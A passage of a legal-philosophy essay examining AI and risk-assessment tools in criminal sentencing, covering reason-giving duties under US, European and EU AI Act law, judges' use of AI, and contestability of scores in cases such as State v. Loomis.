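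If an oracle arrives at a four-year sentence through syntax, the defendant has to serve four years on authority alone, with no answer as to why. This may not trouble someone who only wants correct sentences. On that view, four years is justified if a good judge would impose it because of the harm to the victim, whatever the oracle relied on. A lawyer might even work out the justification afterwards.

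This is a real loss, but Tasioulas accepts that better outcomes can outweigh the value of a good process. If a court explained itself well but imprisoned many people for too long, it would be hard to tell those people that the explanations were worth it. Tasioulas also mentions the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose the algorithm but reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even knowing that the human might make more mistakes. Her report is an impression from her own work, not a survey, but it suggests that some of the people most affected value more than accuracy.

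The idea of an oracle also assumes that every case has one right sentence. Tasioulas notes that the law may allow a range, so that two defendants in identical positions can lawfully receive different sentences. If the law permits anything from three to four years, somebody still has to choose a sentence within that range and have a reason for the choice. Similarly, Suttle and Lillis explain that hard cases, like the split appeal decisions in their experiment, have no agreed right answer against which to check a model.

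No one could recognise an oracle without a separate way of working out which sentences are right. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* examines claims that machines decide more accurately than judges, for instance in bail cases, and argues that this comparison is difficult to make in any particular area of law. Real courts have at most a model with a good record on some chosen measure, and that record does not settle how much to trust the model.

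### Sentencing someone on group statistics alone

Now suppose the court explains the sentence with only a statistic. The judge tells the invented defendant that he will serve an extra year because 48.8% of people with his age, record and drug use reoffend. If the formula is well calibrated and the court does the same to a thousand people like him, about 512 of them will serve an extra year even though they would not have reoffended.

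Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about proof at trial. In L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 example, a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid to get in. The organisers sue one spectator, knowing only that he was there. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, which seems to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". Yet most people think he should not lose the case, even though they might accept an eyewitness who was only slightly more likely than not to be right.

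Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that such evidence lacks a suitable causal connection to what this particular person did. An eyewitness who saw him climb the fence says so because he climbed it, but the count of unpaid seats has no such connection to him in particular. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) proposed a different test, sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if, had the accusation been false, the court would not have believed it. The rodeo figures fail this test because they would look the same if this spectator had paid. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think sensitivity matters to the law because of incentives. If courts found people liable on group figures, obeying the rules would do little to protect anyone from liability.

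The 48.8% also fails the sensitivity test, since the formula would return the same number if this defendant were one of the 512. Incentives make the problem worse for some inputs than others, because he can avoid a fifth conviction but can't avoid being 25.

Volokh has a good reply, although he makes it about witnesses rather than sentencing. People distrust a witness who is a close friend of one side because experience tells them that such witnesses are often biased, and that is also a judgment about a group. A judge who says "young men with records like yours usually come back" relies on the same kind of generalisation as the formula, but without a measured rate. Every prediction relies on some generalisation, because nobody can have evidence of what hasn't happened yet.

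Some evidence about what a defendant will do still differs in kind from statistics. If he has told a friend that he is going back to dealing drugs, that remark may come from the same intention that would lead him to do it. If he has moved away from his old associates and kept a job for a year, that may reflect a change in him. Such evidence can mislead, but it reflects facts about him that a formula with four numbers leaves out, and a court that uses statistics alone cannot consider it.

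Whether a group rate is a good enough reason also depends on what it is used for. If a probation service has 500 places on a drug programme and a thousand people who might benefit, it can reasonably use the group rate to allocate the places, because nobody has to claim that any particular person will reoffend. But a court that adds a year of prison needs a justification it can give to the person serving it. Louisiana's TIGER score was meant to direct help, but once it became a bar to parole, Calvin Alexander had no hearing at which to argue that the group rate was a poor guide to his own risk.

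### Volokh's persuasion test

Volokh proposes to avoid most of these questions by evaluating an AI judge's output and not its method. In his test, a program and, say, ten average human judges decide the same cases and write opinions. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human judge's do. It doesn't have to beat the best judges, because it would replace ordinary ones.

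Volokh uses "persuade" to mean that the panel members come to agree with the result, including any discretionary choice such as the length of a sentence, and not just that they praise the writing. He prefers this to a test of correctness because lawyers disagree about which answers are correct, whereas each panel member can say whether an opinion convinced them. He suggests a different test for questions of fact, using cases where the organisers already know the truth. If the program keeps passing, he would let it move from drafting opinions to deciding cases, much as a law firm promotes an associate whose work no longer needs checking. He adds that this should require constitutional change in the United States.

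Volokh imagines two programs to show that method doesn't matter. Judge Hal applies legal rules that its programmers have entered. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against binding precedents. Volokh would choose Judge Robby if its opinions persuaded the panel more often, even though nobody would describe what it does as following rules. He also says that the opinion only has to give reasons that support the result and need not explain why the program reached it.

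Volokh expects AI judges to write more than human judges do, because they have no personal reputation that could lead people to trust a one-line ruling. An appeal court would have much more to examine in a sentence with a full written argument than in the Fourth Circuit's "no error".

In Volokh's design, the program writes the best opinion it can for every plausible outcome and picks the one it rates most persuasive. Suppose it could write a convincing opinion for two years in prison and another for four. If it rates the four-year opinion slightly higher, the panel reads only that one. If the panel agrees with it, the defendant gets two more years in prison because the program found one draft slightly more persuasive.

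Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation well, and they probably do, but the danger here is a sound-looking argument for one of several defensible sentences. Suttle and Lillis say a judge should be open to persuasion without letting the advocate's skill decide the case, and a panel that grades persuasive opinions faces the same difficulty. Showing the panel the best opinion for each outcome would help a lot. An earlier stage in Volokh's own account works roughly this way, with a human judge reading a draft for each possible result before adopting one.

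Tasioulas objects to separating the opinion from the cause of the decision. He calls a justification that had no effect on the decision a kind of "fool's gold". The separation also matters in practice, because somebody who secretly altered the program to favour certain defendants could leave its opinions as persuasive as before, and a test of the opinions alone might not reveal the change. Volokh treats hacking as one of the main practical risks, so he would not rely on the persuasion test alone.

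### Whether a judgment needs an answerable author

Tasioulas thinks that a program would lack a human judge's commitments even if its stated reasons did cause its decisions. A judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to this decision as the one that the law requires. She could have done otherwise in each respect, so she can take responsibility, and the defendant can regard her as answerable to him. A program cannot make such commitments, in his view, because it cannot ask whether it ought to follow the law at all. He adds that a trial depends on reciprocity, with the defendant and the judge each using their own reason to work out what the same law requires of them.

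Volokh regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results, and would give them up if something else produced better ones. Tasioulas replies that people can value an answerable judge even when they strongly disagree with her decision. That seems true of many losing parties, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy a court should give up to keep an answerable judge. His argument is about machines that replace appeal judges entirely, and it has much less force against a risk score that a judge weighs with other evidence, since the judge can still answer for the sentence.

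Defenders of AI judges can argue that somebody always chose the system, its training data and its settings, and is answerable for those choices. Tasioulas agrees that this is important but calls it a different kind of responsibility. An official who approved a model last year can defend its general performance, but she has probably never heard of this defendant and can't say why he got four years. The problem may be worse with a company's secret model. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, complains that nobody can examine the reasoning of proprietary systems or argue against it on appeal, while their owners can adjust them in secret. Publishing the model would end the secrecy, as it would with COMPAS, but there would still be no person who had decided the case.

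Judges seem to share the reluctance. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, Stern (2024), an appeal judge in New South Wales, reports a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decision-making, at least for now. Judges have an obvious interest in that belief, and it could be wrong even though it is widely held.

The strongest argument for requiring an answerable author is practical. Someone has to be able to tell the defendant which considerations were enough to justify this sentence, listen to his objection, and change the decision or defend it to a higher court. A program might one day do parts of this well, but for now it is the judge's responsibility, and signing the reasons is not enough to meet it. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) discusses how generative AI could give overworked officials a recommended result and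 reasons for it, ready to approve, and raises the question of whether officials have a duty to think that they may not delegate. A judge who signs such a draft unread has adopted reasons that neither she nor anyone else has considered. If the defendant's lawyer asks why four prior convictions called for prison, the judge will have to look in the draft for the answer.

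## The legal duty to state reasons

Most legal systems require judges to give reasons for a sentence, but a few lines are often enough, and the duty concerns what judges say more than how they reached their decision. Legislators and courts developed this duty with human judges in mind. The European Union has since added rules for decisions that rely on automated systems, and some of these rules let a person ask what part the system played.

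### Federal sentencing in the United States

The federal sentencing statute, *18 U.S.C. § 3553*, requires the court to state in open court its reasons for the sentence it imposes. The Sentencing Guidelines recommend a range based on the offence and the defendant's record. If the judge sentences within the range and it spans more than 24 months, she must also explain why she chose that point in it. If she goes outside the range, she must give a specific reason, both aloud and on a written form.

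In Rita v. United States (2007), the Supreme Court explained how much a judge must say to justify a sentence. Victor Rita faced a range of 33 to 41 months for perjury and related offences. He asked for a sentence below that range because of his poor health, the danger he would face in prison after working in criminal justice, and his more than 25 years of military service. The judge asked about each point, then said little more than that he could not find the range "inappropriate" and that 33 months was "appropriate". In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court found this brief explanation sufficient because the arguments were simple and the record showed that the judge had listened. A judge must say enough to satisfy an appeal court that he has considered the arguments and has "a reasoned basis for exercising his own legal decisionmaking authority". A judge who rejects a party's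 serious argument for a different sentence should normally explain why.

Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the judge should have mentioned Rita's military service. In his view, a defendant convinced that the court treated him fairly is more likely to be rehabilitated, so the explanation matters to the defendant as well as the appeal court.

A judge who departs from the guideline range has more to explain. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave Brian Gall 36 months of probation. Gall had left a drug conspiracy years before anyone charged him, finished college and started a business, and the judge set this out in a detailed memorandum. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It also held that a large departure needs a stronger justification than a small one, and that failing to explain a sentence adequately is a "significant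 procedural error".

A judge's failure to explain a sentence doesn't always help the defendant. Henry Steiger was on federal probation for fraud when he committed murder. The guidelines recommended 12 to 18 months for breaking the terms of his probation, but the judge imposed 20 years without giving a reason. When the judge asked whether anything needed amplifying, Steiger's lawyer said no. In *United States v. Steiger* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit abolished its rule of automatically sending back unexplained sentences. A defendant who didn't object at the hearing must now show, among other things, that the missing explanation affected his substantial rights, and he can't show this if the record makes the judge's reasons clear.

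That seems right for Steiger, since the hearing had been almost entirely about the murder. But it could work badly where a risk score influenced the sentence. If a judge reads that the defendant is "high" risk and imposes a long sentence without comment, the appeal judges may find a good reason in the record, such as a string of convictions, and never learn that the rating was decisive.

The Second Circuit, another federal appeal court, has been stricter. In *United States v. Rosa* (2020), it found that failing to explain the maximum prison terms was a plain error, even though it could infer several likely reasons from the record. According to Criminal Legal News' *District Court's Failure to Offer Explanation for Its Sentence Constitutes Plain Error*, the court's earlier decisions held that a judge's stock statement that she had considered the statutory factors and the lawyers' submissions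 was not enough, but that adopting the presentence report in open court can be. If such a report contained a risk score, the judge could adopt the report's conclusions without discussing the score.

These are federal rules. State courts impose most American sentences, including those where judges see COMPAS scores, and they follow their own statutes.

### The European Convention and unexplained verdicts

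Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing. The European Court of Human Rights has long treated reasons as part of a fair hearing, although the article doesn't mention them. In Hadjianastassiou v. Greece (1992), it held that courts must state their grounds clearly enough for the accused to use a right of appeal. In Ruiz Torija v. Spain (1994), it held that a court need not answer every argument but must specifically answer any that could decide the case.

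Juries are hard to reconcile with this duty because they usually give no reasons. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man convicted of murdering a politician after a Belgian jury answered "yes" to a few short questions. Britain and Ireland joined the case out of concern for their own juries. The Law Gazette reported the British government's argument that a jury's verdict follows a detailed summing-up by the judge, which serves the same purpose as reasons.

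The Strasbourg judges largely accepted this. According to Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury*, they held that a trial without reasons can be fair if other safeguards let the defendant understand why the jury convicted him. These safeguards include the judge's directions, precise questions to the jury about each defendant, and a right of appeal. Taxquet won his case, and €4,000 from Belgium, because the questions were too general to show which evidence had persuaded the jury.

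The test leaves a lot of room for disagreement. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium*, a woman who had killed her five children complained to the European Court of Human Rights that neither the jury's verdict nor the judgment sentencing her gave adequate reasons. In 2016 the Court found no violation. The dissenting judges, whose opinion Lexploria reproduces, applied the same test and concluded that she could not have understood why the Belgian courts held her criminally responsible.

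Taxquet allows a jury to convict without giving reasons only where the rest of the procedure shows what the decision rested on. Someone could cite the judgment to defend an opaque model, but the model would have to meet the same condition. A published formula with its inputs listed in the report might meet it fairly well. A language model that receives a whole case file and returns "four years" has much the same defect as the questions put to the Belgian jury, because the defendant can't tell which facts mattered. The comparison between juries and models is untested, and a jury usually decides only guilt, leaving a judge to explain the sentence.

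### Sentencing remarks in England and Wales

Section 52 of the Sentencing Act 2020 requires the court to state its reasons in open court, "in ordinary language and in general terms". The judge must also explain the effect of the sentence and what will happen if the offender doesn't comply with it. She has to identify any relevant sentencing guidelines and explain how she followed them, or why following them would be contrary to the interests of justice.

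In R v Chin-Charles (2019), the Court of Appeal described the offender as the first audience for sentencing remarks and encouraged judges to keep them short. The US federal test in Rita puts more emphasis on satisfying the appeal court. The English approach is more useful to most defendants, who will never read an appeal judgment. However, a judge who explains badly faces little penalty, because the main question on appeal is whether the sentence was manifestly excessive or wrong in principle. Poor reasons may prompt the appeal judges to look harder at the sentence, but are seldom enough on their own to shorten it.

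Section 52 does not require the judge to explain how a risk formula works. She could tell the hypothetical defendant, "The probation service assesses you as a medium risk, and I accept that." This would give one of her reasons in ordinary language, but he still would not know how close he had come to being assessed as high risk.

### What Article 86 of the EU AI Act offers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a right to an explanation that is separate from any national rule about judgments. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page, gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Several phrases in the text limit what a defendant could get from this right.

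The right belongs to "any affected person subject to a decision" that has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The person must consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but need not prove the harm. Anyone facing prison would easily meet this condition.

The decision must be "taken by the deployer on the basis of the output" of the system. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, and must also give the explanation. This fits a bank that scores a customer and refuses a loan, but fits sentencing poorly. In the Netherlands, the probation service runs a risk-assessment instrument called OxRec and reports the result to the court. The service only advises the court, which makes the decision but arguably doesn't use the system. A defendant could ask either of them for an explanation and be referred to the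 other.

The EU Court of Justice closed a similar gap in data protection law in SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023). A company produced credit scores and lenders made the decisions, and the court held that the score itself counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court might read Article 86 the same way, but it has not had to decide.

The system must also be listed as "high-risk" in Annex III of the Act, under any point except point 2 (critical infrastructure). Two entries matter most here. Point 6(d) covers systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, where the assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts.

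The word "intended" is hard to apply to language models, because the Act defines a system's purpose mainly by what its provider says it is for. A company that sells a sentencing assistant to courts is clearly covered. The position is less clear when a judge types the facts into a general chatbot, which its maker probably never offered for that purpose. Article 25 may treat someone who puts a general system to a high-risk use as its new provider, which would be an odd result for a judge.

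Article 6(3) exempts listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence the decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to finished human work, checks for departures from past patterns of decisions, and preparatory tasks. A tool that only numbers the pages of a case file should be exempt. A tool that summarises the file for the judge could be called preparatory too, although a bad summary can change a defendant's sentence. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, so it can't cover a recidivism score that falls under point 6(d).

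In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms"), the Dutch justice inspectorate examined whether particular formulas count as AI systems. The probation service argued that OxRec is not AI because it doesn't keep learning. The inspectorate replied that the Act doesn't require continuous learning, and classed OxRec as high-risk AI. It decided that Static-99R, an instrument for sexual offences, is not AI because people had devised its scoring rules. On that view, a Dutch defendant could eventually have a right to an explanation of one score in his report but not the other, even though both come from published formulas and give the court an estimate of how likely he is to reoffend.

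Someone who meets all these conditions can obtain a clear and useful explanation of what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and of what the decision mainly consisted of. Neither requirement clearly extends to an account of how the system reached its output. If the invented defendant lived in the EU, he might receive this answer: "A statistical tool rated you as medium risk. The officer agreed and recommended supervision. The main considerations were your previous convictions and drug use." That might well be enough, even though it leaves out the weights, the percentage and the cut-offs.

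Paragraph 2 also allows EU law, or national law that complies with it, to restrict the right or make exceptions to it. Under paragraph 3, the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere.

### Why the dates differ

The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The Service Desk marks no amendment to the text of Article 86.

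It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article is in the chapter on remedies, not the one on high-risk systems, so it has arguably applied since August. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. A defendant's lawyer risks nothing by asking for an explanation now, but would be unwise to count on getting one before December 2027. The Act's ban on predicting crime *solely* from profiling or personality traits has applied since February 2025. The inspectorate thinks OxRec avoids this ban because a probation officer makes the final assessment.

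For OxRec, the inspectorate gives a much later date, 2 August 2030, for most of the requirements. The date is later because OxRec has been in use since 2018, and a transitional rule in Article 111 gives public authorities until 2030 to bring systems already in use into line, unless they significantly change the design first. The inspectorate wrote before the Omnibus, so its date comes from the Act's original timetable.

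The transitional rule may also discourage the probation service from retraining OxRec, which the inspectorate recommends doing periodically on newer data. If retraining counts as a significant change in design, the service would face the Act's duties sooner than if it left the instrument unchanged.

### Data protection law and two rulings from Luxembourg

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which governs personal data, already applies to authorities that investigate and prosecute crimes or carry out criminal penalties. Article 11 prohibits basing a decision *solely* on automated processing if the decision has an adverse legal effect or a significant effect on the person, unless a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The safeguards must include at least a right to human intervention. The preamble also mentions obtaining an explanation, but a preamble does not create a right by itself.

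Louisiana's parole rule would probably count as solely automated decision-making in the EU, since a moderate risk score alone rules out a hearing. Most risk scores fall outside Article 11 because an official considers them along with other evidence. It can be hard to establish how substantial that consideration is. Dutch probation officers' conclusions matched OxRec's in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024, and the inspectorate could not tell whether the officers would have reached different conclusions without the tool.

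In Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19, 2022), the EU Court of Justice considered a directive under which authorities screen airline passengers against "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective judicial remedy.

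The ruling interprets one directive about air travel and is not a general ban on machine learning in criminal justice. Its first objection wouldn't apply to OGRS3 or OxRec, whose weights stay the same until somebody changes them, or to a language model with fixed weights. The second objection would still apply to the language model. That objection rests on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so lawyers could raise it in other areas where EU law applies.

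Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025) concerns what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

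That suggestion works well for a simple formula. A court could tell the invented defendant that with no prior convictions his score would have been 29.9%, just inside "low", and that a fifth conviction would have made it "high". He could then check his record and see whether a mistake in it might matter. The suggestion works less well for a language model, whose answer can also depend on the wording of its input.

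The company that made the credit assessment also claimed trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't settle the matter in advance by always favouring the company. In State v. Loomis (2016), by contrast, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a COMPAS score even though the defendant could not see how the software had calculated it.

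Dun & Bradstreet has limited reach in criminal cases because it applies only to automated decisions under the GDPR. The Law Enforcement Directive contains no matching right to information about the logic involved, so which law covers an agency can matter a great deal. The Dutch inspectorate applied the GDPR to the probation service, so a defendant there could try to combine this ruling with SCHUFA and argue that his OxRec score was itself an automated decision.

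### Whether a judge can adopt a model's answer

In a Northwestern University survey of 112 judges, 60% reported using at least one AI tool and just over 22% reported using such tools weekly or daily, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). Using a tool to search documents is very different from letting it decide a case, but the figures make it worth asking what would count as a judge's own reasoning.

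Suppose a judge asks a language model to sentence the invented defendant, and it answers "three years". She then writes a paragraph explaining why four convictions call for three years. In all three systems this would usually appear to satisfy the duty, because appeal courts examine the reasons she stated and don't ask for a list of everything she consulted. If she thought about the answer and agreed with it, there is little to object to. But she might have written an equally good paragraph for two years or for four. In that case the model's answer determined the sentence, though her stated reasons would be the same as if she had thought about it and agreed.

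American federal law offers an argument against the second kind of judge. Gall forbids a sentencing judge to presume that the Guidelines range is reasonable, and requires an "individualized assessment" of the defendant. The Sentencing Commission published the Guidelines and based them on tens of thousands of past sentences. If a judge may not presume that even the Guidelines are right for a defendant, it would be strange to let her presume that a chatbot's answer is. Rita's reference to the judge's "own" authority supports the same conclusion, although the Supreme Court was not considering AI when it decided the case in 2007.

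In Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a judge's copying from one side's submissions doesn't by itself invalidate a judgment, though it disapproved of the practice. The trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his judgment almost word for word. To have such a judgment set aside, the losing party must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently.

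This is a sensible test for AI drafts, but they would be harder to challenge than copied submissions. In Cojocaru, the other side had read the submissions and could answer them before the judge decided, and could later prove the copying by comparing them with the judgment. A defendant does not normally see what a judge typed into a language model or what it produced.

### What Phillips v. Parlade decided

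In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada considered an allegation that a state judge had delegated a decision entirely to software. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a family case, had filed five motions, and the judge, Mari Parlade, denied them together. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade said that the motions lacked a required heading. Phillips replied that the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He inferred that software had checked the motions and that Parlade had not looked at them.

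Judges have absolute immunity from civil claims over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made wholly by AI, with no human thought, is not a judicial act. The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the claim, reasoning that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that the dispute concerned a case before Judge Parlade (Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*). Phillips also cited no authority for his argument that using AI left the judge with no jurisdiction at all.

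Under the decision, Phillips could not bring this lawsuit against Judge Parlade even if all his allegations were true. Judge Navarro did not find that Judge Parlade had used AI, and Berman notes that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Navarro also did not decide whether a judge may delegate a ruling to AI, or whether such a ruling would be upheld on appeal. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports Volokh's point that a litigant in this position can still appeal, seek other remedies or file a disciplinary complaint.

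The case was also poorly suited to settling any larger question. A hurried clerk could have missed a lower-case heading as easily as a program could. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) counts this as at least Phillips's tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with state courts, none of them successful. Judicial immunity depends on the type of act and protects even judges who behave very badly, so the ruling gives no support to the idea that an AI-made sentence would meet the duty to give reasons.

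### Other rulings and guidance for judges

Two Latin American rulings bear more directly on delegation. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a decision about a child's medical care in which the judge had questioned ChatGPT and quoted its answers. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before using ChatGPT. It also held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. In October 2025, an appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a criminal conviction whose text still contained a line offering a revised section "ready to copy and paste". The appeal judges objected that nobody could tell how far the trial judge had relied on AI.

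Both courts cared about the order of events and who did the thinking. But both had unusually clear evidence, because one judge had disclosed what he did and the other had left the program's message in his judgment.

American cases have mostly come to light through invented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) describes opinions that Judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate withdrew after an intern and a law clerk had used generative AI. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* describes a Georgia divorce case in which an appeal court overturned an order that relied on cases that did not exist. The trial judge had signed the order after the husband's lawyer drafted it. These cases show judges signing text without checking it, which probably nobody would have noticed if the citations had been real.

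The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, commented on judges' use of AI in February 2026 when it reviewed a Texas election case. The trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI to help with such a case, and he had also drawn on this trial in an article, *Judging AI* (2025). According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the appeal judges wrote that AI must not replace legal judgment and that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing theirs. They were not sure whether he had used AI in this case, and their comments set no test for later cases.

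Official guidance is clearer about delegation but weaker on enforcement. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance, adopted in July 2025, cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and tells them to verify AI output. The guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for everything issued in their name and advises against using AI for legal analysis. It also says they are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

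This last point is reasonable when a judge used a chatbot to tidy up her grammar, but it also means that a defendant may never find out that a judge asked one how long the prison term should be. Article 86 would go further than the older duty to give reasons, because a court that used a high-risk system would have to explain the system's role to a defendant who asked. The defendant would still need some reason to suspect that the court had used one.

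## The right to know and challenge a score

Contestability is a defendant's practical ability to find out what a decision rests on and to challenge it. To challenge a risk score that a court used, he needs to see the facts that went into it and have either the method or some way of testing it. He also needs time, usually an expert, and somebody with the power to change the decision.

Being able to contest a score is different from having it explained. A probation officer might tell the invented defendant that his four convictions and his drug use did most to raise his score to 48.8%. He can't test whether that is true if the formula is secret, but with the formula and a calculator he could check the score without any explanation. Under the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a defendant might therefore learn what to dispute without getting the means to dispute it.

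### Eric Loomis and his three arguments

The best-known American ruling on this problem is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, saying he drove the car. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but "read them in", so the judge could still consider them.

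The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three of its scales: pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report warned that these scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including under supervision) and the risk assessment tools. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

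Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and called an expert, David Thompson, who testified that the court did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS.

On appeal, Loomis based his arguments on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but could not check the score's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret. He also argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence, while COMPAS describes groups, and that the score took his gender into account.

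The court rejected all three. On individual sentencing, it accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department had explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision could score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases. The court expected judges to use similar discretion, and held that a group score could help them tailor a sentence to the individual as long as it was not the determining factor.

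Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and the court never found out who was right. Loomis thought COMPAS might count being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that using gender made the predictions more accurate and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his gender. He had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which is difficult when nobody outside the company can say how gender affected the score.

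### Whether a defendant who can check his answers can check his score

Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could check whether these answers were right, and he could see the scores and argue that other information showed they were wrong. In response to the accuracy argument, the court said it thought this gave him enough opportunity to challenge the scores, but that premise deserves more scrutiny.

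Checking the answers works well for one kind of mistake. If a clerk has given the invented defendant a fifth conviction, he can look at the form and say that he has four. But suppose every answer is right and somebody has entered the weight for prior convictions as 0.3 instead of 0.2. His total is now:

z = −1.5 + (0.3 × 4) + 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35

This gives a probability of 58.7%, which moves the defendant from "medium" to "high". He checks every answer on the form and finds his age, four convictions and drug use recorded correctly, but his score is still wrong by almost ten percentage points. Such an error is plausible, since Dutch inspectors found wrong weights in OxRec.

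He might discover the weight by comparing his score with another prisoner's. Suppose a man of the same age, with the same drug use but five convictions, has a score of 65.7%. The odds of reoffending (the chance that a man will, divided by the chance that he won't) are about 1.42 for him and 1.92 for the other man. In a formula of this kind, each conviction multiplies the odds by the same amount. Here that amount is about 1.35, which corresponds to a weight of 0.3. The correct weight of 0.2 would multiply the odds by only 1.22.

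Even then, he would know only that the formula uses 0.3. To show this was a mistake, he would need the approved formula or records of what happened to thousands of similar people. COMPAS would make this even harder because it reports a score from 1 to 10, and two people with different raw scores can get the same number.

The court's other suggestion, that Loomis could point to information showing the score was wrong, has a similar weakness. Suppose a defendant tells the judge that he has stopped using drugs. She should probably lower her estimate of his risk if the score doesn't already reflect this, but if it does, she would be counting the same fact twice. She can't tell whether it does without knowing what the score includes and how much each part counts.

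New York's parole board denied Glenn Rodriguez parole in 2016 despite his excellent record of rehabilitation. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported the following year that Rodriguez had found what he considered a wrong answer about disciplinary problems in his COMPAS assessment. But he couldn't find out how much that answer counted, so he couldn't show the board that correcting it would change his rating.

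As the invented formula showed, a small error can change a rating when a much larger one does not. A prisoner who knows the formula can tell which errors are worth challenging. Rodriguez had to ask the board to consider an error without being able to say what difference it made.

### Limits and written warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider it when deciding whether a defendant can live safely under supervision in the community, but it can't be the determining factor. They may also consider it when diverting low-risk people from prison and when setting the conditions of probation. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

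These limits are hard to separate in practice. A judge who decides that a man cannot be safely supervised in the community has nearly decided to send him to prison. Loomis's judge had listed the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, yet the court concluded that he gave COMPAS "little or no weight". Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. An appeal court would often struggle to tell from a transcript whether a judge had considered a score or relied on it.

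Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now state the limits on its use. The court also said that the report should warn the judge that:

1. the company has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores
2. the scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual
3. some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk
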